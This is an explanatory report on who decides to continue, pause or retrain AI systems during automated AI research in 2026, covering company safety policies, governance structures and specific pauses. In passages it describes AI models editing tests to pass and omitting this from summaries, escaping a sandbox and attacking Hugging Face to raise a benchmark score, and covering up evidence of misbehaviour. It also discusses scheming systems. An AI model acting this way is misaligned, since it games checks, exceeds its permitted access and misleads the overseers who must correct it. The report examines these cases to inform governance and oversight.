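# Who should decide whether to continue, pause or retrain AI during automated AI research

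## What is being decided, and what changes when AI does the research?

Companies that develop advanced AI train a model, test it, and then use it to help build the next one. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it does well on large amounts of text and on practice tasks. People used to think up all the experiments, write the code and read the results themselves. By 2026, AI systems did a good part of that work at the leading companies, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When such a system seems to have gone wrong, someone has to decide whether to let it continue, pause it or retrain it. At present, a few of the company's executives, founders and directors decide, mostly on evidence that the company holds. The dispute is over whether they should decide alone.

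Suppose a company's newest model, which no outsider has used, runs most of the company's experiments. It proposes changes to the training method, writes the code, starts the runs and summarises the results for a few dozen researchers. One of them reads the logs and finds that the model several times edited a test so that its own change would pass, and left those edits out of its summaries. The cause could be a bug, a badly worded instruction, or misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims or uses methods its developers did not intend. Nobody can tell yet which it is, and the next big training run starts in nine days.

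### The options and their costs

The company can continue. It loses nothing in the first week, and the training run starts on schedule. But if the fault is real, the model's code, its experimental results and the training examples it wrote all go into building the successor, and anyone who tries to correct the fault later will first have to find them.

It can continue with limits. People could approve each change before it runs, or the company could bar the model from some kinds of work. Business Standard reported that Anthropic adopted a limit of the second kind on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier (the highest level of general capability reached so far), Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects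 that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. That is a fair worry about most limits based on the type of work, since a tool that makes training more reliable serves both. Limits also take staff time and remove some of the speed that made the model useful.

A pause is a temporary stop, and the word is vague unless one says what stops: training, research use, testing or public release. A company can stop using a model for research and go on selling it. A pause gives the company time to find out whether a suspected fault is real, but its main drawback is that the company loses ground to rivals. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the 14-day rule, he also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of the company's next model (the first and largest stage of training). Anthropic had already disclosed a delay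 of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, according to Tech Trenches. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches also reports that he wrote in October that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI said that its pause of training and evaluation in September set it back against competitors. Pausing can also reduce safety if a less careful rival takes the lead or if safety researchers lose the use of their best tool.

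Retraining means further or repeated training to correct a fault, starting from the current model or an earlier one. It takes computing power and weeks of specialists' time, and the company may struggle to tell whether it removed the fault or only its visible signs. In the example above, the model runs the experiments, so someone must also decide whether it may help correct itself.

A rollback returns the work to an earlier version of the model that the company trusts more. It is quick because the earlier version already exists, but the research slows down if that version is less capable. Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model in autumn 2026 guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Such guesses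 are poor evidence of real output, but they help explain why researchers might resist a rollback. A rollback also leaves in place any code and data the suspect model has already contributed.

The company in the example might combine these options: stop using the model for research, give the experiments to the previous model and retrain the new one in the meantime. The choice is hard largely because a delay immediately affects the company's own schedule and revenue, while the harm from a misaligned research system is uncertain, may come much later and may fall on people outside the company.

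### What automated research is, and where it happens

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. In October 2026 Anthropic described a similar process in a neighbouring field, in which Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model used the score to improve its next attempt, with no human input between rounds. Business Standard reported that some of the circuits were at least ten times better than published ones. In AI research, the design would be a change to a training method, and the score would come from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do.

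Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. In the full version, the process needs no humans. Amodei has called this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and wrote that current AI cannot do it but may be able to in the near future. The partial version, in which humans are still needed, is already ordinary practice and can matter a good deal by itself. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

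All of this takes place under internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available for access or use only to the organisation that develops it. An internal system may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than its public counterpart. It may also do work that no customer would give it, above all building its successor. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more and more of their best systems internal, perhaps for the systems' whole working life. They reasoned that a model that can do the work of AI researchers is worth more to its developer in research than on sale, and that secrecy keeps information from rivals.

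Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. They describe an incident in July 2026 in which several instances of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of an internal sandbox, a closed test environment. The models took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A safety check done only before public release would have come too late to prevent this.

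### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The share of the work that AI does is different from the speed of the whole company, but public discussion often confuses the two.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development comes closer to measuring this, with an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads in this sense, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings depend heavily on where the raters put the boundary between leading and helping, so the direction of the change is safer to rely on than the 26%.

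In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention.

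Research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, which people in the field call research taste. There is less evidence about how well AI does this. Fist and Khan cite an Anthropic project in which AI models had to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance on the problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. The gap is large, but the comparison covers only one problem and two people.

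Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The best outside evidence comes from a later report by METR, which studied internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews with key staff from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have found 1.3 or 3 times surprising. The estimate relies on Anthropic's composite index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

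METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough figure as 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without its AI, instead of 2 times.

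These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The index consists of tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate the models' abilities, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth in the earlier period may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. METR's estimate could also be too low, for instance if index scores have understated the models' effect on real work. METR treated the staff's guesses of a 12-fold productivity gain as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort in informal polls and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

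METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times given in an Anthropic document on a released model, Haiku 5.5, because METR counted models the public had not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the trend jumped once, at Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

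Anthropic's position shifted within days of METR's assessment. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published its safety document for Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trajectory, but a company that waits for a released model to meet the threshold will act later than one that relies on its forecasts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible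 that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, months before either statement, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that measurement is getting harder.

### What automation changes for whoever decides

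**Fewer people need to know or agree.** Engineers, data teams and testers each see part of a large training project, and any of them can object, refuse, or take a worry to a colleague. As AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) take over more of the work, a small group with the best model and enough computing power could do it without telling anyone else. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate power in this way without anyone outside detecting it. Having fewer researchers also makes it less likely that someone will happen to read the logs, as one person did in the example at the start.

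**Less time passes between generations of models.** According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. These dates are only a rough guide to the time between generations, because some of the models may be further training of a shared base. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic probably completed two of the three runs in that time. A careful judgement about one model can easily come after its successor is already in use. To address this, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. At the pace of those three runs, another model could finish training before the wait was over.

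**The system under judgement produces part of the evidence.** When a model writes the tests, runs them and summarises the logs, the people deciding whether to trust it are relying partly on the model's own work. Anthropic's automation index, which includes ratings by the company's own models, is a mild case. A worse one is a "scheming" system, which Stix and colleagues describe as one that covertly pursues misaligned goals. A company might unknowingly use such a system for its research, or even in place of its safety researchers. METR wrote in October 2026 that AIs had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record what models do as security-critical infrastructure. The company in the example would therefore want records that the model could not edit and a reviewer who did not depend on the model's summaries.

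It is reasonable to think the change is still small. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Fist and Khan add that shortages of computing power or data, or diminishing returns to research effort, could hold progress to its current rate, and that skill at tasks with checkable answers may not transfer to messier work. If the change is small, people still choose the direction of the research, enough of them are present to notice trouble, and a suspect model is a problem much like any other faulty tool.

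That view is more accurate about autonomy than about pace. Assistance alone seems to have roughly doubled the pace, which already leaves less time for a decision while researchers are still directing the work. The speed-up was also larger than informed people expected. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

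Forecasts of full automation differ widely. A simple METR model projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while the writer Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, projects that AI research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. The published index figures behind such a projection cover about six months, which is very little to extrapolate from. The number of people who still have to know or agree is harder to establish than either speed or autonomy. METR saw Anthropic's headcount data and its attribution of progress to particular staff, the kind of records that could answer this question.

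## Who has the power to decide inside the companies?

Anthropic formally requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, to agree before a model that may be dangerous goes ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind work in a broadly similar way. Staff assess the model, senior people decide, and a board or committee can step in, usually later. These rules come from safety policies that the companies wrote and can rewrite. Charters and share classes matter too, because they determine who can replace the people deciding.

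### How Anthropic decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the main occasion for a decision is the Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. Staff specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" about the assessment and any resulting plans for development or deployment.

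The two people who approve the report then send it, with their decision and the staff's criticisms, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The board and the Trust therefore usually learn of the decision after the two have made it.

Anthropic's board and Trust each have a veto in one important case. A company can defend a risky model by arguing that it adds little danger to a world where rivals' models are already dangerous. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This requirement restricts an argument that could otherwise excuse almost anything. But Anthropic did not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. The people who write and sign the report would probably decide, and an executive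 who wanted to avoid the vote could justify the decision on other grounds.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear and receives reports of possible breaches. This is a lot to give to one employee. Anthropic has added some protections: staff can report a breach anonymously, at least one other executive can receive reports, and a complaint about the officer must be able to reach a board member. At least 200 employees must see the full Risk Report, whereas until July everyone with regular clearance saw it. That minimum is less than 4% of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to thezvi. The rest of the cleared staff still get a lightly redacted version.

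These rules also apply to models the public can't use, which matters a good deal for automated research, but they apply mostly after the fact. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research are well above those of models in earlier reports. It must automatically cover any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

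This doesn't require Anthropic to publish the analysis before the model starts work. The officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which may include the start of internal use, but Anthropic doesn't define "relevant". The model in the opening example runs most of the experiments, but a few dozen researchers still supervise it, so it might not count as fully autonomous. Whether the rule applied would then depend on Anthropic's own estimate of the model's risk.

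### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier rule was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with ones that depend on its competitors.

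Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
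- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. It will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival. This omission matters a great deal because, as Amodei himself says, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and would often have to do so without knowing what its rivals have internally.

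Anthropic argues in its defence that total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others carry on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, and a pause that only changed which company was ahead would be hard to justify. But a rival's carelessness also makes it more profitable to continue, so the promise lapses when the company is most tempted to break it.

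The timing of the change is also grounds for suspicion. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company wrote two weeks earlier that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold for AI research, though it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic therefore changed the rule when it was close to applying, though this doesn't show that the company did so to avoid it.

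Anthropic could always have dropped the old pledge by revising its policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Still, breaking a plain public promise has consequences, and a promise with several conditions is easier to get out of.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, but this doesn't require it to pause, so nobody can use it to make the company do so. Later that month it gave the Trust regular briefings and the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The May amendment mostly concerned chemical and biological weapons.

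The July amendment narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic no longer counts the threshold as crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays constant or falls because other sources of progress are drying up. It reasons that the existing trend may continue in such a case, while the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. That is sensible as a definition, but both promises to delay depend on the threshold, so the amendment narrowed them too. The promises became immediately relevant in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

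The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The Trust only has a right to be consulted. The executives and the board could therefore remove the Trust's veto over marginal-risk arguments without its consent, although the Trust could respond by replacing most of the board.

### Who can replace the deciders at Anthropic

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, to the US regulator on 26 October. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, the largest initial public offering on record according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

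The public bought Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share, owned by Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, explains that this share's voting weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new shares, so nobody can dilute it. Seven co-founders control Founder LLC, with one vote each: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (his sister, who is president and chairs the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

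Any four of the seven founders can direct the share's vote, though some decisions need a larger majority, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders. Dario Amodei therefore does not control the company's votes alone. Each founder also owns ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the total votes after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the votes.

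Shareholders don't vote on whether to pause a training run. The founders' share matters when shareholders vote on other matters, such as an investor's proposal or the election of directors. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and shareholders elect the rest.

The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. The Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. To remove him, it would have to rely on directors who were willing to do so, or replace those who weren't.

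Shortly before the listing, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, which left it without a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), describing the company on 7 October, lists the Trust's directors as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have won a vote that divided the Trust's directors from the others. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the listing, so the tie-break may not have survived.

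The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Both came to the board through the Trust. The Trust is meant to limit the executives, but its control of most board seats has also helped put one of them in a position to influence the choice of some directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's control, and exempts it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

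It is harder to establish who can overrule the Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which a supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and the size of the required supermajority increased over time. loops found no such override in the charter before the listing. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. loops therefore presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which is not public.

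After reading the S-1, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' power probably comes from Class E shares, which have no economic value but let non-founder staff vote on certain special matters. If so, people whose work the Trust is supposed to oversee can remove its power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Wall Street Journal, describes the Trust as opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. For example, marginal-risk arguments require its approval.

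Suppose the Trust concluded that Anthropic should stop using its newest model for research, and the chief executive refused. The Trust could request an outside review of the latest Risk Report, but the reviewers would have about 30 days to complete it. It could also urge its directors to act. If they declined, it could remove them, find replacements and wait for the new majority to order a pause or dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not outvote the Trust when it elected the replacements, but they and the employees might try to overrule it. These steps could take longer than the nine days left before the next training run in the opening example.

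According to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus, the founders lose control if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, which used the October filing, put the delay at about three years. In either case, the Trust would keep its seats and ordinary shareholders would vote on the rest. thezvi expects the founders to lose control well after Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI. The founders will therefore probably still be in control when Anthropic has to decide whether to continue, pause or retrain AI during automated AI research.

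### OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

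OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level. One of the dangers OpenAI tracks is AI self-improvement, where "Critical" broadly means fully automated AI research. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. As written, this is firmer than Anthropic's current promise because it does not depend on which company is ahead. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, made an exception for competition, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

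OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight body in September 2024. The Decoder listed its members as Zico Kolter, the chair, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Senior management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns.

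The safety committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the reorganisation, but obtained conditions in return for not doing so. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The safety committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair may attend the company's board meetings but does not sit on the board. On safety and security questions, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

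The committee can therefore stop a release whatever argument the company makes for it. The veto of Anthropic's Trust is narrower, since it applies only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision. But the foundation and the company had almost the same directors at the time of the agreement, so any dispute between the two boards would largely have been among the same people. The committee's express power to halt also applies to releases, and a model that OpenAI only uses internally to build its next model is never released. The committee oversees development as well, and the board could reverse a decision to continue it, but that power is less definite, and someone would first have to tell the board about the decision.

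### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. When a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe), and an internal governance body decides whether it is good enough for release. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal deployments for capability levels that concern automated AI research. This suits decisions about automated AI research better than a rule about release, because the review comes before the model is in wide use.

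No outsider takes part in that decision. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders had tried to obtain a more independent legal structure from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 policy | OpenAI, 2025 rules | Google DeepMind, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
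| **Who recommends** | Staff specialists | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the safety case |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he designates | Internal governance bodies |
| **Who must know** | Board and Trust, after the decision; at least 200 staff | Safety and Security Committee | Mainly people inside Google |
| **Who can overrule** | Board; the Trust by replacing directors, or by veto if marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Board; the committee can halt a release | Google and Alphabet management |
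| **Internal research use** | Some models, mostly through later disclosure | Some significant internal agents | Large-scale use at certain capability levels |
| **Training** | Promised delay in two situations | Halt at the Critical level without adequate safeguards | No general duty to stop |

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and nothing prevents the other companies from rewriting theirs as often, so the date of each policy matters.

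Power is more concentrated at Meta and xAI, where one man can overrule everyone else and no shareholder vote can remove him against his will. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of its votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk and to withhold one that posed a "high" risk. But the framework dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so speeding up AI research would not by itself have triggered it. xAI's August 2025 framework relied heavily on benchmark scores, including a limit on how often a model lies in a standard test.

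### When OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. The board had the authority to do this. Its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and Altman had helped to design the structure that let them act against investors' wishes.

Altman returned five days after the board dismissed him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The board could no longer keep its decision without losing the company. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned. D'Angelo, who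 had also voted for the dismissal, stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI's board had the votes to remove Sam Altman as chief executive but could not make the removal last. The people it needed to run the company without him supported him, and Microsoft supplied the computing power. Whether Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's committee could enforce a long pause depends partly on what staff and suppliers would do once it had lasted more than a week.

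The case is a limited test of safety decisions. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision badly, and employees had little reason to give up their jobs or equity for a decision they didn't understand. A board that ordered a six-week pause, published its evidence and kept the chief executive would be asking for much less, and might well succeed.

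Automation could also shift power away from employees. In 2023 the staff's threat to leave OpenAI was powerful because the company could not do research without its researchers. If AI did most of that work, a mass departure would do less damage, and control of the models and computing power would matter more. A board might then find it easier to resist its staff, but a chief executive would also find it easier to ignore worried employees, who have been one of the few groups able to stop a company from the inside.

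Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend in 2023 answering investors and clients who wanted to know whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. The obstacles to a sudden boardroom revolt are reassuring for people worried about losing money, but they would also hinder the Trust if it tried to act quickly against a chief executive.

### Should founders have this much control?

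The best argument for founder control is that a pause costs money now and its benefits may never be visible. Ordinary shareholders could punish managers for pausing or replace them with people who would resume. At Anthropic they can't, because the founders' share prevents any group of investors from outvoting the founders. This makes credible the company's warning to investors that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts the near-term value of their shares. Founder control also makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the company and its models. The events at OpenAI support the general worry about financial pressure, because people with money at stake pushed hard, and successfully, to undo the board's decision.

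Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times objects that public shareholders can do nothing if Anthropic's management proves unequal to the task. He compares the company's stated purpose with "Don't be evil", the motto Google's founders adopted before Google went public. Seven years after the listing, the US Federal Trade Commission charged Google with deceiving its users about privacy. The comparison is stronger than he makes it, because Google's founders held special voting shares throughout those years, which shielded them from shareholders but did not keep the company to its motto.

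Hiltzik also asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and used the board majority against them. thezvi doubts the Trust for a different reason, calling it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Honest, independent trustees can still lack the technical knowledge to challenge a chief executive who says a suspect model is safe enough to use.

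Investors are also only one source of pressure. Founder control doesn't reduce the pressure from a rival that is three months behind, and the founders have large shareholdings of their own. It protects whatever the founders want to do, so Zuckerberg's majority at Meta would protect a decision to speed up as well as a decision to stop. Anthropic's arrangement is probably better than ordinary shareholder control for a pause that the founders already favour. If they opposed the pause, the Trust would usually have to act through the board, and nobody knows whether the directors, the employees and the companies that supply the computing power would cooperate.

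## How were the pauses and retraining decisions of 2026 made?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work several times in 2026. In every case the company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. Outsiders discovered some of the faults and tested some of the models, but there is no sign that any of them could have prevented a restart. OpenAI mostly stopped after something had gone wrong. Anthropic did the same in the summer, but it says that no incident caused the delay it announced in November.

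### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test in a closed environment and reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models had to score as high as possible on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to raise their score. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

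Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. The evidence that led to OpenAI's August pause therefore came first from Hugging Face.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to reports that the models had gone "rogue". She argued that people were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy, and that OpenAI had set the task and given the models the means to do it. The disagreement affects whether the models needed retraining. If the fault was mainly in the test environment, OpenAI could build a better one and put the same models back to work, but it would also have to retrain them if they had learned to treat restrictions as obstacles to a good score.

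### OpenAI's August pauses

OpenAI also disclosed in July that it had suspended internal use of a model designed for long tasks, and in August it stopped much more.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, a model it had not yet released. Early evaluations and outside experts' assessments suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the model's weights and more monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks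 down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

This pause had a fairly clear condition for restarting work, because staff could check each activity against a list of requirements. But OpenAI wrote the list and did the checking itself. It promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment, which would come after internal work resumed. Sam Altman was already saying that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available.

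On 18 August OpenAI announced a second, broader pause. It had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the developer rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and the early findings on Astra as the two developments that had shown the growing risk. The company planned to secure its research environments, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. The plan addressed both possible faults in the Hugging Face case, the environment and the models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety.

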